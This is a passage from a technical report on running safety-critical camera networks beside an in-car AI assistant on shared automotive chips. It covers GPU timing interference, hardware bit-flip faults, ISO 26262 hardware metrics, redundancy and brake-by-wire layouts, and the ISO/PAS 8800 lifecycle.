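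Each kernel's threads are grouped into blocks. The GPU assigns a block to a compute unit, which NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor, once that unit has enough free registers and local memory. The block normally stays there until all its threads have finished. The robotics version of Thor has 20 compute units. Each has its own registers and first-level cache, but all share a second-level cache and the main memory. On a vehicle chip, the processor cores use this main memory too.

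In the running example, the first convolution reads the camera picture and its trained parameters from memory, and each block computes one part of the result. The next kernel can read that result quickly if it is still in the second-level cache. If the assistant has since filled the cache with its own parameters, the GPU has to fetch the result from main memory.

Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti (2024) point out in *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* that once a program has put a kernel into a stream, it no longer controls the kernel's timing, which then depends on the driver and the GPU.

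### How much delay a frame can absorb

Suppose the camera network needs 20 ms per picture when it runs alone, and a new picture arrives every 33 ms. The network finishes each picture before the next one arrives as long as the slowdown factor stays below 33/20, or 1.65. At a factor of 1.6 it takes 32 ms, which leaves 1 ms to spare, but a factor of 2 raises the time to 40 ms, which is too long.

If the network still processes every picture in order, it falls about 7 ms further behind with each one. After ten pictures, the list of detected objects is 67 ms late. If it always jumps to the newest picture, it handles 25 pictures a second and loses one in six. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car travels about 0.67 m for each lost picture.

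### Five ways to share

| Method | What it separates | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Programs take turns on the whole GPU | Caches, main memory and the driver's queues |
| Priorities and preemption | Urgent work goes first and can interrupt other work | The same as with time slicing |
| Division of compute units | Each program has its own compute units, registers and first-level caches | Second-level cache, internal connections and main memory |
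| Hardware-partitioned instances | Compute units, and on data-centre GPUs also parts of the cache and memory | On the robotics version of Thor, at least the main memory |
| Dedicated accelerator | All of the accelerator's computing circuits | Main memory, unless the accelerator has its own |

When programs take turns on a GPU, switching between them adds time. At each switch, the GPU may have to save the registers of every compute unit to memory, and when a program resumes, the caches are full of another program's data. Lesage and colleagues ran two copies of a matrix multiplication program at once on NVIDIA's Xavier chip. Each copy took about 28 million clock cycles, 3.5 times the 8 million it took when run alone. Fair turn-taking with no switching overhead would only have doubled the time.

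An engineer can at least estimate how long an urgent program waits for its turn. NVIDIA's *Tegra GPU Scheduling Improvements*, a guide for an older version of its vehicle software, recommends that low-priority programs run for at most 1.5 ms at a time. Switching programs may take another 2 ms before a timeout, and resetting a program that fails to give way takes 1.5 ms. A single high-priority program therefore waits at most 5 ms. The guide's recommended maximum turn for such a program is 11.6 ms, so the camera network would need two turns and could wait before each:

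20 ms + 2 × 5 ms = 30 ms

That fits into 33 ms, but the formula covers only the waiting time. Refilling caches and memory traffic from the processor cores may also slow the network while it runs, and the remaining 3 ms allow its running time to grow by a factor of only 1.15. If driver monitoring also had high priority, with turns of 5 ms, each wait could reach 10 ms and the total 40 ms.

Priority determines which work runs next, and preemption determines how soon the running work stops so that it can start. NVIDIA's GPUs can either wait until the current work is finished or interrupt it in the middle of a kernel and save its state. The guide recommends mid-kernel interruption for low-priority programs because their workloads are unpredictable.

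Without preemption, a kernel can delay another by holding registers, even if it is doing no computation. In *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025), Elvinger, Strati and colleagues ran a language model on an H100 data-centre GPU beside a kernel that only slept for about 10 ms. The model's 90th-percentile time per token rose from 7.5 to 16.6 ms. The sleeping kernel occupied 2,048 of the 65,536 registers in each compute unit, but one of the model's kernels needed 64,512 registers per block, so the GPU could not start it until the sleeping kernel had finished.

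Giving each program its own compute units avoids this kind of blocking. NVIDIA's "green contexts" do this by tying a stream to a chosen set of units. An older NVIDIA tool, the Multi-Process Service, only caps how many units a program may use, so two programs can still use the same ones. When Elvinger and colleagues ran two copying programs on separate units, they still found interference through the shared cache. With 8 MB of input or less per program, neither slowed down. With 16 MB, the slowdown factor reached 2.15 because the two programs' data no longer fit in the cache together. Above 26 MB, it settled at about 1.12 because each program's data no longer fit in the cache even when it ran alone.

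Dividing the GPU also slows processing. In the same study, a language model took 14.2 ms per token with the whole GPU and 16.9 ms with about half the compute units. A copying program on the other half raised this to 22 ms, a further slowdown by a factor of 1.3.

NVIDIA's version of hardware-partitioned instances, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), also divides the second-level cache and the memory channels on data-centre GPUs, though only in a few fixed configurations. Alternatively, a carmaker can run the camera network and the assistant on different accelerators. Qualcomm's SA8797P, for example, has a neural processing unit as well as a GPU. NVIDIA's comparison of its chips lists a Deep Learning Accelerator for Orin, but only the GPU in the same row for Thor.

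### What the released software supports

A chip's hardware may support a kind of sharing that its released software cannot yet use. For the vehicle version of Thor, NVIDIA (2025) lists a GPU scheduler with high, medium and low priorities and a way to measure memory bandwidth. In August 2026, NVIDIA announced that a newer release, DriveOS 7.2.5, helps driving, instrument displays and infotainment run side by side on the GPU, and can restart a failed GPU without resetting the system. However, NVIDIA's developer guide labels 7.2.5.0 a pre-release version that is not for production. NVIDIA does not mention MIG in either the feature list or the announcement.

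Both describe the scheduler as working within a single virtual machine. In the running example, a type 1 hypervisor would put the camera network and the assistant in separate virtual machines. A carmaker would have to establish with NVIDIA whether the priorities hold between them, or else put both programs in one virtual machine and give up a layer of memory protection. Some GPU designs address this case. Imagination, a GPU designer, promotes hardware virtualisation that lets several virtual machines share one GPU, and gives a car's dashboard as one example. A carmaker would still need to measure how well this works, because the description comes from the vendor.

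MIG only recently became available on Jetson Thor, the robotics version. In the forum thread *MIG Configuration Not Working on Thor*, NVIDIA told a user that the first software release did not support MIG, although the chip's documentation mentioned the feature. With the June 2026 release, NVIDIA promoted MIG as a way to run "deterministic mixed-criticality workloads" in two isolated instances. However, NVIDIA's *Jetson Linux Release Notes r39.2* (2026) describe MIG as a technology preview and a work in progress, and recommend only two of its configurations.

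MIG instances on Thor are also less isolated than those on a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's Jetson guide, *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, lists 0 GB of separate memory for every type of instance. In *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a developer found that the GPU splits into instances of 12 and 8 compute units that share memory. While the larger instance was serving a language model, a new program on the smaller one hung at startup. NVIDIA's staff could not reproduce the fault with a different program. Another user reported in *SoC Engines Don't Work When MIG Is Enabled on Jetson Thor* that other processing engines on the chip failed while MIG was on. Two forum posts are weak evidence, but they fit the "technology preview" label. For now, a carmaker should not base a safety argument on MIG in Thor.

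In the thread *GPU scheduling parameters*, NVIDIA states that programs can adjust the GPU's time slices only on its vehicle software, not on Jetson. Measurements from a Jetson board therefore do not necessarily apply to a car, even when the chips are closely related.

### Which operators slow down

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PairSight*, measured interference operator by operator, with each program on its own compute units. They write an operator's slowdown factor as

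δ = T_share(p, q) / T_solo(p)

Here p is the number of compute units the operator has, counted in pairs, and q is the number its neighbour has. T_share and T_solo are the operator's running times with and without the neighbour running. Using the same p in both measurements separates interference from the effect of having fewer units. Suppose the camera network takes 20 ms on the whole GPU, 25 ms on 12 of the 20 units, and 30 ms on those 12 units while the assistant is also running. The slowdown factor is 30/25, or 1.2. The deadline depends on the full 30 ms, so an engineer has to allow for both the interference and the smaller number of units.

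Two operators sharing the accelerator could slow each other by very different amounts. When a linear operator, which mostly computes, ran beside batch normalisation, which mostly moves data, the linear operator kept most of its speed, while batch normalisation ran far more slowly than it did alone. In tests with operators from four real networks, those that mostly compute took about as long as they did alone, whichever operator ran beside them. The operators that took more than twice as long all depended heavily on memory. But some memory-heavy operators barely slowed down, and the same operator could be almost unaffected by one neighbour and take more than twice as long beside another.

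Liu and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for an operator's running time:

T ≈ T_compute + N × (L + Q)

N is the number of times the operator accesses the shared cache or main memory, L is the normal time per access, and Q is the extra time each access spends queuing behind the neighbour's requests. A neighbour can increase only Q, and the increase has little effect if N is small. A GPU can also hide some of the waiting by running other threads, so two operators with the same N may slow down by different amounts.

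It is therefore unsafe for a memory-heavy program to be paired with a compute-heavy one on the assumption that both will run well. The emergency brake may be the less affected program when it shares the accelerator with the assistant, because much of its camera network consists of convolutions, which mostly compute, while a language model generating text depends heavily on memory. Any slowdown of the assistant is acceptable.

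A few operators with a high factor need not make the whole network late. Suppose the network spends 14 of its 20 ms on operators with a factor of 1.05 and the other 6 ms on operators with a factor of 2.2:

14 × 1.05 + 6 × 2.2 = 27.9 ms

The factor for the whole network is then about 1.4, and the network finishes within the frame. If the memory-heavy operators took 11 ms instead of 6 ms, the total would be 33.7 ms and the network would finish late. Engineers can make a network less memory-heavy, for example by merging operators so that intermediate results stay in the compute unit.

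These measurements come from the A10 and A100, data-centre GPUs with their own fast memory. On a vehicle chip with slower memory that is shared with the processor cores, more of a network's operators may have to wait for memory.

### When the GPU slows the processor cores

Reserving the whole GPU for one program would still leave programs on the processor cores exposed to interference. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured this on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. Its chip is not automotive, but its 20 Arm cores and GPU share memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB per second, the same as Thor's.

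The cores ran tasks such as mapping obstacles and calculating distances from a pair of images while a language model generated text on the GPU. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as without the model. When Zhang and Ma repeated the test on a server whose GPU has its own memory, the tasks did not slow down. The task with the 10 ms deadline in the previous section can take at most 1.67 times as long and still finish on time, so by these figures it would miss its deadline if it ran alongside the language model.

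Giving the model fewer GPU compute units, even 8 instead of 48, barely helped the CPU cores. A language model needs little computation per byte, so a small part of the GPU can generate nearly as much memory traffic as the whole. The usual remedies are also unavailable, because the chip exposes no memory bandwidth counters and has Arm's MPAM partitioning switched off.

Zhang and Ma worked around this by controlling when GPU work starts. Their scheduler knows how many bytes each layer of the model reads, and it learns from past runs how much a gigabyte of GPU traffic delays each task on the cores. It then converts a task's spare time into a byte allowance:

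allowance = (deadline − time without interference) / delay per gigabyte

The task with the 10 ms deadline has 4 ms to spare. If each gigabyte the assistant reads delays the task by 2 ms, the assistant can read at most 2 GB without making the task miss its deadline. It reads about 4 GB for every token, so the scheduler runs the model a few layers at a time and pauses it in between.

In tests with four mixes of tasks and models, this was the only method that consistently kept every task on the cores within a limit of 2% missed deadlines. Simply pausing the GPU whenever a task was active did much worse, missing 84.8% of deadlines in one detailed test, because the GPU first finished the token it was working on. That took about 70 ms, at least as long as the longest deadlines.

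A 2% limit on lost results may suit a household robot, but at 30 pictures a second, it would allow the emergency brake to lose 36 results a minute.

### Can measured times support a timing claim?

For a simple microcontroller, analysis tools can calculate an upper limit on a program's running time from the code and a model of the hardware. Lesage and colleagues at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA had no such model for Xavier's GPU, so they treated each kernel as a black box and measured its running time from start to finish.

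Their 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, since Xavier is two generations older than Thor, but they show how much longer than normal a rare delay can be. A network for detecting and avoiding drones completed 113 runs a second alone and 49 beside a second copy of itself. Fewer than 0.5% of its kernels took more than ten times as long as the same kernel's fastest run, but the worst took 1,200 times as long. Even without a second copy, the worst took around 200 times as long. A slowdown of 1,200 times would stretch a kernel that takes 10 µs at its fastest to 12 ms, nearly all of the 13 ms that the camera network in the running example has to spare. The researchers let the chip's clock speeds vary with load, but the range they give could explain a factor of about 11 at most.

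They also tried a lock that allows only one program's kernels on the GPU at a time. The simplest way of enforcing the lock brought the worst case back to around 200 but cut throughput from 49 to 25 runs a second.

The longest time measured in a test is only a lower limit on the longest that can occur. An hour of driving gives 108,000 pictures. If none is late, and late pictures occur independently, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three an hour. A thousand hours without a late picture would lower this upper limit to three per thousand hours. Both upper limits hold only if the tests resemble real use, including what passengers ask the assistant.

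As with the processor cores' caches, the heaviest load does not necessarily cause the worst slowdown. Engineers therefore have to vary the size and timing of the competing work to find the worst case.

The usual response is to add a margin. For example, a carmaker might require the highest measured factor to stay below 1.3 when the deadline allows 1.65. The margin covers small differences between test and road, such as a hotter chip or a longer conversation with the assistant, but not delays like those on Xavier. Nobody has a sound way to calculate how large it should be without knowing the GPU's internal rules.

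Admission control holds back the assistant's kernels when they would make the camera network late. *Mosaic* (Strati, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that predicts how much each new kernel would slow the urgent program and admits it only if the total stays within a target. The scheduler kept the 99th-percentile running time below the target or very close to it on data-centre and desktop GPUs. Under two earlier approaches, one of which divided the compute units, the 99th-percentile running time of an image-recognition network rose to as much as 3.4 times its value when the network ran alone. Even if the 99th percentile meets the target, 1% of pictures can still be late, which at 30 pictures a second is one every 3.3 seconds on average.

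Such schedulers depend on accurate predictions. The predictor from Liu and colleagues had an average error of 4.3% for networks it was trained on and 30.2% for language models it was not trained on. Taking 100 extra measurements reduced the latter error to 13.5%. If the predicted slowdown factor were 1.5 and the true value were 30% higher, the camera network would slow down by a factor of 1.95 and miss its deadline. An update that replaces the assistant's model could cause an error this large.

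Reserving hardware for the camera network removes more of the uncertainty. If the network has its own accelerator, the assistant cannot occupy its compute units or registers, and only memory traffic still has to be limited. The server in the *Ripple* study suggests that a second chip with its own memory also removes interference through memory, but carmakers then lose part of the savings that led them to consolidate.

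A deadline monitor runs outside the accelerator, for example on the chip's safety island, and checks whether a fresh result has arrived for each picture. The carmaker can then prove instead that the monitor detects every late result in time for the car to react safely. This is realistic because the monitor is a small program on simple hardware with predictable timing. Measured maxima for the GPU are still needed to support a claim about how often emergency braking will be unavailable, but that claim can be statistical. The monitor does not prevent late results, so the carmaker still needs margins, admission control or reserved hardware to keep periods without emergency braking rare and short.

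## Hardware faults and the loss of the central computer

A deadline monitor detects late results, but a hardware fault can also make the camera network deliver wrong results on time. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes tests of an image classifier running on an AI accelerator in a proton beam, which causes faults much faster than natural radiation does. In one series of 100 pictures, the first 61 answers were as expected and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed one. Every health indicator stayed normal. At 30 pictures a second, 39 wrong answers would last 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 18 m.

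Other faults stop the whole computer. They are easier to notice, but they disable every function that runs on it.

### From a flipped bit to a missing pedestrian

Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in memory. How much damage this does depends mainly on which bit it is. Computers usually store a fractional number as a sign, an exponent (its order of magnitude) and a mantissa (its digits). If one bit flips in a 32-bit parameter with the value 0.5, the new value could be:

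- 0.50000006, if it is the lowest bit of the mantissa
- −0.5, if it is the sign
- about 1.7 × 10³⁸, if it is the highest bit of the exponent

If the parameter belongs to a filter in the camera network's first convolution, the huge value affects the filter's output everywhere, because the network applies the filter to every part of the picture. Later layers combine that output with those of other filters and calculate a box and a score for each possible object. The error may raise the scores of boxes that contain nothing, which creates ghost objects. It may also mask the pattern that identified a pedestrian, so that the pedestrian disappears from the list of detected objects.

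Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, observed both effects when they flipped one random bit at a time in three object detectors processing street scenes and everyday photos. Flips in intermediate results silently changed the list of correct, false or missed objects in 0.4% to 1.8% of pictures, and flips in parameters did so in 1.5% to 4.2%. With flips in intermediate results, one detector produced an average of 333 ghost objects per corrupted picture of everyday scenes. Another produced no ghost objects on street scenes but lost a third of the objects it had found before.

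How long an error lasts also matters for emergency braking. A flip in an intermediate result affects one picture, and the tracking program can ignore an object that appears or disappears for 33 ms. A flipped parameter affects every picture until the computer reloads the network. A stuck bit, which keeps the same value whatever the chip writes to it, may never recover.

Qutub and colleagues simulated stuck bits with a street video of 126 pictures and used a simple tracker to find ghosts that appeared in at least 10 of 15 consecutive pictures. About 1.8% of stuck bits in intermediate results and 3% of those in parameters produced a persistent ghost. Ghosts from parameter faults covered more than 83% of the picture on average. In the running example, such a ghost could make the car brake for no reason.

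### Why most errors vanish

Most hardware errors don't change a network's answer. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers. Flipping bits in a detailed simulation of the accelerator's multiplication circuits changed the network's top answer in 0.55% of cases on average (0.11% to 1.00%, depending on the network). Flipping bits in the software's variables instead changed it in 2.98% of cases on average. Tests that ignore the hardware can therefore make a network look several times more vulnerable than it is.

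Some errors disappear inside the accelerator, for example when a circuit multiplies a corrupted parameter by zero. Others reach the next layer but are too small to matter. In *Strix*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that errors in the mantissa had almost no effect on accuracy even at high error rates, while errors in the sign and exponent reduced it markedly. The networks that Tonetto and colleagues tested used 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent, so a single bit flip can turn 3 into −125 but cannot produce a value near 10³⁸, as a flip in a floating-point exponent can.

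A classifier also outputs only one answer per picture, and a small error rarely changes which class scores highest. The camera network outputs a position, size and score for every object, so a fault has more ways to affect its output. The rate for an object detector is probably higher than 0.55%.

Testing every possible fault would take too long. *TreeFI* (2026) describes a way to group stored values for which bit flips have similar effects, so that engineers can run more of their tests on the groups that matter most. Random tests can miss the few dangerous faults. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In a driving simulator, flipping two random bits in openpilot's network caused no collisions. When the team searched for the most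 harmful bits and flipped them at the most dangerous moments, 24.5% of 400 simulated drives ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision.

An earlier study counted more than 53 billion possible pairs of bit flips in a production driver-assistance system, so a random fault is very unlikely to hit one of the most harmful pairs. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip could target those pairs directly. The random tests flipped only sign bits, so they may understate the harm from random faults, which can also flip exponent bits.

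### Faults in the computing circuits

A permanent defect in a circuit can do more than flip one bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at NVIDIA, simulated defects in a data-centre GPU that held a single signal at 0 or 1. Running 63 small arithmetic programs, they recorded about 25,000 cases in which the GPU gave a wrong result without reporting an error, and 28,000 in which it reported an error or hung.

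About half of the corrupted values became zero, and only 1% became infinite or "not a number", the errors that software can check for most easily. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of a compute unit's output. In the camera network, a large block of zeros could look much like an empty road. A complete network would mask some of these errors, but single-bit tests like those of Qutub and colleagues represent such defects poorly. When a fault changed a value without turning it into zero, infinity or "not a number", it flipped only a single bit in less than 40% of cases.

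### Protections on the chip

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the memory controller can restore it. One more check bit covers all the data and helps to reveal when two bits have flipped. The controller can then report the error but cannot repair it. Guan and colleagues give the number of check bits for n data bits as

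⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1

The memory needs 8 check bits for every 64 data bits. It could not correct the double bit flips in the openpilot study, but it would report them, and the computer could then reload the network from storage if engineers had programmed it to do so.

Error correction protects stored data but not the circuits that compute with it. The GPU that Tung and colleagues simulated had error-correcting memory and still produced thousands of silent errors. Small controllers often use lockstep cores, in which two cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. Doing the same with a large AI accelerator would be expensive. In tests by Guan and colleagues, networks took 1.83 to 3.68 times as long with triple redundancy, where three results go to a vote.

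Their own design, an extension of an open-source accelerator, uses checksums instead. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices. If C = A × B, then

(sum of A's rows) × B = sum of C's rows

The accelerator calculates both sides and compares them, and a similar check on the columns shows which value is wrong. Together with protection for registers, local memory and other operations, this made networks take less than 7% longer to run. The protection added 8.7% to the chip area and 16.8% to power use in a large configuration. A carmaker cannot add these circuits to a finished chip.

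In-system tests, often run at startup, send known patterns through the circuits and compare the outputs with the correct ones. They can find permanent defects, including those in the protection circuits, but a defect that appears during a drive may go unnoticed until the next test.

A watchdog detects when a program's regular signals stop, but it can miss a fault that leaves an accelerator running but producing wrong results. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes a fault-tolerant accelerator for satellites, found that observable faults in the original design's controller mostly caused wrong results rather than hangs.

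The safety island has separate power and clocks, so it can respond when the rest of the chip fails. On the robotics version of Thor, it also has redundant processors and its own memory. The platform monitors temperature, voltage and clock signals, and passes errors to the island and to the external safety microcontroller. In the running example, an island could switch off emergency braking and warn the driver, but it is far too small to run the camera network.

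NVIDIA states that its development process for this version meets ISO 26262 requirements up to ASIL D, but that the chip meets only the ASIL B requirements for random hardware failures. A careful design process reduces mistakes but does not stop a sound circuit from failing later.

### Hardware targets for ASIL D

Part 5 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers three measures of random hardware failure. Engineers express failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours.

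| Measure | What it covers | ASIL B | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | The share of the safety-related failure rate that is harmless on its own or covered by protection | At least 90% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | The share of the remaining failure rate that does not come from hidden faults, which could become dangerous together with a second fault | At least 60% | At least 90% |
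| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) | The rate at which hardware failures violate a safety goal | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |

Texas Instruments, a chipmaker, describes the two percentages more simply, as coverage for detecting or preventing single-point and latent faults. A broken comparator between two lockstep cores is a typical latent fault. The cores still work, but if one later fails, the comparator won't report the difference between their outputs.

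Hardware can meet the percentage targets and still have too many dangerous failures. If the hardware behind a braking function has a safety-related failure rate of 2,000 FIT, a single-point fault metric of 99% leaves 20 FIT of dangerous failures, twice the ASIL D limit. The carmaker would need better diagnostic coverage or fewer parts that can fail.

If the network masks a fault, engineers may count that fault as harmless. If transient faults in the multiplication circuits occur at 100 FIT, the average rates from Tonetto and colleagues would leave 0.55 FIT or about 3 FIT unmasked, depending on how the engineers inject the faults. But masking depends on the network, so a carmaker that relies on masking would have to measure it again when an update replaces the network.

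### When one cause disables both channels

A second channel, meaning a second complete path that can perform the function, can make a dangerous failure very unlikely. Engineers often calculate the risk with a fault tree. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) describes how such a tree breaks a hazardous event down into component faults joined by AND and OR gates. If both channels must fail for the function to be lost, an AND gate multiplies their failure probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

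In a common-cause failure, one event disables both redundant channels. The channels may share a voltage regulator, a clock or a cooling pump. They may also run the same software, so that one unusual message crashes both. Two copies of the same camera neural network would probably miss the same pedestrian even if they ran on hardware with no shared parts.

Suppose each channel fails at a rate λ of one in a million per hour, and a share β of 1% of these failures affects both. If a failed channel can stay unnoticed for T hours, the average rate of losing both is roughly

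βλ + ((1 − β)λ)² × T

With a check every hour, the shared causes contribute 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which uses up the entire ASIL D budget of 10 FIT. Independent failures that happen to coincide contribute about 10⁻¹² per hour, 10,000 times less. A third channel would not help if the same causes could disable it too.

Without checks, a failed channel could go unnoticed for 10,000 driving hours, which is longer than most cars last. Coincident failures would then contribute almost 10⁻⁸ per hour as well. The standard therefore also limits latent faults.

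The value of β is hard to know in advance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), written for nuclear power plants, uses a scoring method with eight categories. β ranges from 0.001 with the best score in every category to 0.3 with the worst. In the example, this range would put the shared contribution between 1 and 300 FIT. Separating the power supplies may therefore reduce the risk more than buying better chips.

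### Splitting a requirement between two channels

Engineers can sometimes meet a high safety grade with two elements developed to lower grades. ISO 26262 calls this ASIL decomposition. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), an ASIL D requirement can become:

- ASIL C(D) and ASIL A(D)
- ASIL B(D) and ASIL B(D)
- ASIL D(D) and QM(D)

The letter in brackets is the original grade. If A to D count as 1 to 4 and QM as 0, each pair adds up to 4.

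Each element must be able to meet the safety requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. For unwanted full braking, which the earlier example rated ASIL D, the carmaker might develop both the braking software on the central computer and a limiter in the brakes' own control unit to ASIL B(D). If both ran on the central chip, they might share its power supply and hypervisor, which would then have to meet ASIL D because a fault in either could defeat both elements.

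Decomposition allows each element to be developed less rigorously, but the hardware targets for the whole function stay the same, so two ASIL B channels must together stay below 10 FIT. This is difficult to show for two partitions on one chip if the chip meets only the ASIL B requirements for random failures.

### One chip, two chips or separate computers

| Layout | Cost | Shared causes of failure | What can remain |
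|---|---|---|---|
| One partitioned chip | Lowest, with one set of memory and one cooling system | Chip supply, overheating, main memory, hypervisor | The safety island, if its own supply and clocks still work |
| Two chips in one box | A second chip with its own memory, but one housing | Power to the box, cooling, water or crash damage, common software | The other chip, if the fault stays within one chip |
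| Separate computers | Highest, with extra housings, wiring and cooling | The car's power network, common software or design errors | The other computer, if it has a separate supply |

A second chip or computer can take over a function only if it has the necessary software, sensor data and connection to the brakes. If one chip runs the cockpit and the other runs driving, the car still loses emergency braking when the driving chip fails.

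Suppliers disagree about how much to combine on one chip. Qualcomm sells chips for both combined and separate designs, and promotes the single-chip Ride Flex as a way to reduce complexity, cost and development time. According to Gasgoo's *Cockpit-Driving Fusion, Qualcomm Unveils Another Major Move*, carmakers have selected Ride Flex for nine models, and developers can build and test their software on one platform.

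The supplier Aptiv also favours fusion. It sells complete systems and owns Wind River, which makes a hypervisor and a real-time operating system. Aptiv's *The Next Step in Mixed-Criticality Processing* reports that sharing a chip between instrument displays and infotainment, which both need a graphics processor, helps cut system costs by 20%. Aptiv acknowledges that driver assistance is harder to combine with the cockpit because it needs a fail-safe design and more accelerators.

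Mobileye sells EyeQ driver-assistance chips, so it has an interest in keeping a separate driving chip in the car. Mobileye's *The shift towards centralized intelligence* (2025) recommends connecting its chips to the rest of the vehicle while keeping driving functions strictly isolated. The company warns that merging everything on one platform can create bottlenecks and that a later software update could unintentionally affect braking. The timing interference covered in the earlier sections supports this concern. Neither Aptiv nor Mobileye gives failure rates for the layouts.

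Non-luxury cars can also have a second large chip. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the two-chip Leapmotor D19 went on sale in April at prices from RMB 219,800.

The choice depends mostly on what the car must do after a failure. For emergency braking with an attentive driver, a single chip may be acceptable if the car reliably switches the function off and warns the driver. A car that lets the driver look away must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps steering and braking, perhaps in reduced form, until the driver takes over or the car stops. That requires a second computer or chip with separate power, and putting the two in separate boxes makes it much easier to prove that they are independent.

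### Braking without the central computer

In the running example, losing the central computer stops the camera network and the tracking program, so the car loses automatic emergency braking. The brakes still work because they have their own control unit, which typically also runs antilock braking and stability control. If that unit fails too, the driver can still brake in a conventional system, which has a hydraulic path from the pedal to the wheels.

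Brake-by-wire replaces the hydraulic path with electrical signals from the pedal to a controller, which commands an electric brake at each wheel. Heil, Zuzga and Babul (2025), in *Applying Specialized System Analysis for Brake by Wire in Software Defined Vehicles*, modelled such a system at General Motors, with a main controller, a backup controller and two power grids. Grid 1 supplies the left front and right rear brakes, and grid 2 supplies the other two. The backup controller may offer only ordinary braking, without antilock braking or stability control, which keeps its software simpler.

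| Failure | Brakes that still work | Controller in charge | Antilock braking and stability control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | All four | Backup | Lost if the backup is a simple one |
| Grid 1, when it is the main controller's only supply | Right front and left rear | Backup | Lost if the backup is a simple one |
| Grid 1, when the main controller can also use grid 2 | Right front and left rear | Main | Antilock braking may continue on the two working wheels |

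The first row follows from the layout, because the backup has its own connections to all four brakes. Heil and colleagues analysed the two grid failures in detail. Connecting the main controller to both grids keeps more functions available, but it adds circuits that can fail and links two supplies that were separate before. Even their simplified model had 59 possible single failures and 1,654 combinations of two, and they expect tens of thousands of combinations in a production car.

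The model does not include automatic emergency braking. If the camera network runs only on the failed computer, the backup controller can still brake when the driver presses the pedal, but it receives no pedestrian detections and so cannot brake for pedestrians automatically. Keeping emergency braking available would require a second perception system, perhaps a simpler one that uses radar.

The layout allows both controllers to sit in one central box or in separate units. If they share a box, water or crash damage could disable both, and the driver would have no mechanical backup. Separate boxes are therefore probably worth their extra cost for brake-by-wire.

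*Architecting Safety-Critical Systems for AI-Enabled Software-Defined Vehicles* (Srinivasaraghavan, 2026) extends this kind of brake system to central computers that also run AI. Its proposed framework combines safety islands, separate power domains and hardware partitions, and sets limits on delays, including the time a backup needs to take over. In Heil and colleagues' model, the backup detects that the main controller has failed when the controller's messages stop arriving for too long. If detection and takeover last 0.2 seconds during braking at 100 km/h, the car travels almost 6 m before the backup applies the brakes.

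## Specifying and testing a learned component

Backup controllers and separate power supplies help when hardware fails, but not when the camera network misses a pedestrian while the computer is working properly. To limit such misses, the carmaker has to state in advance how well the network must perform and then measure whether it does. Engineers can learn little about a trained network from the usual methods for ordinary software.

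### Why code coverage says so little

Under ISO 26262, developers should trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and measure how much of that code their tests run. For example, the tracking program might contain a line that requests braking when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. An engineer can find this line, read it and test a value on either side of the limit.

The camera network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers. No line describes a pedestrian, because that information lies in millions of parameters that work only in combination. Processing any picture runs nearly every line, so testing with one photograph of an empty car park could give almost 100% line coverage.

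The standard also calls for developers to correct every error they find. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) consider this the standard's main limitation for automated driving. Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They give the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m. Intensive testing will always find cases that violate this requirement. Retraining may fix those cases, but nobody can be certain that the component will meet the requirement for the next new combination of light, clothing and background.

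The older methods still apply to the software around the network, such as the code that resizes images and loads parameters. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating battery charge, therefore begins by separating the parts that stay under ISO 26262 from those that need ISO/PAS 8800.

### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes a series of activities, each of which produces evidence for the safety argument. It sets no pass marks for neural networks. ISO explains in the introduction that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements.

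| Phase | What engineers do | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | Define the situations and the data format the network has to handle | Roads, speeds and weather, plus the camera's resolution and picture rate |
| AI safety requirements | Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable limits | Highest acceptable rates of missed and ghost pedestrians, largest distance error |
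| Data | Specify, collect, label and check the pictures | Enough pedestrians at night, in rain and partly hidden |
| Design | Choose the type of network and the measures against its errors | A detector small enough to finish each picture in time |
| Verification | Test the network against its requirements | Detection rates on pictures that the developers have never seen |
| Validation | Confirm that the complete function is safe in the vehicle | The car brakes for dummies on a test track |
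| Operation | Collect field data and re-examine the safety argument | A new kind of scooter that the network overlooks |

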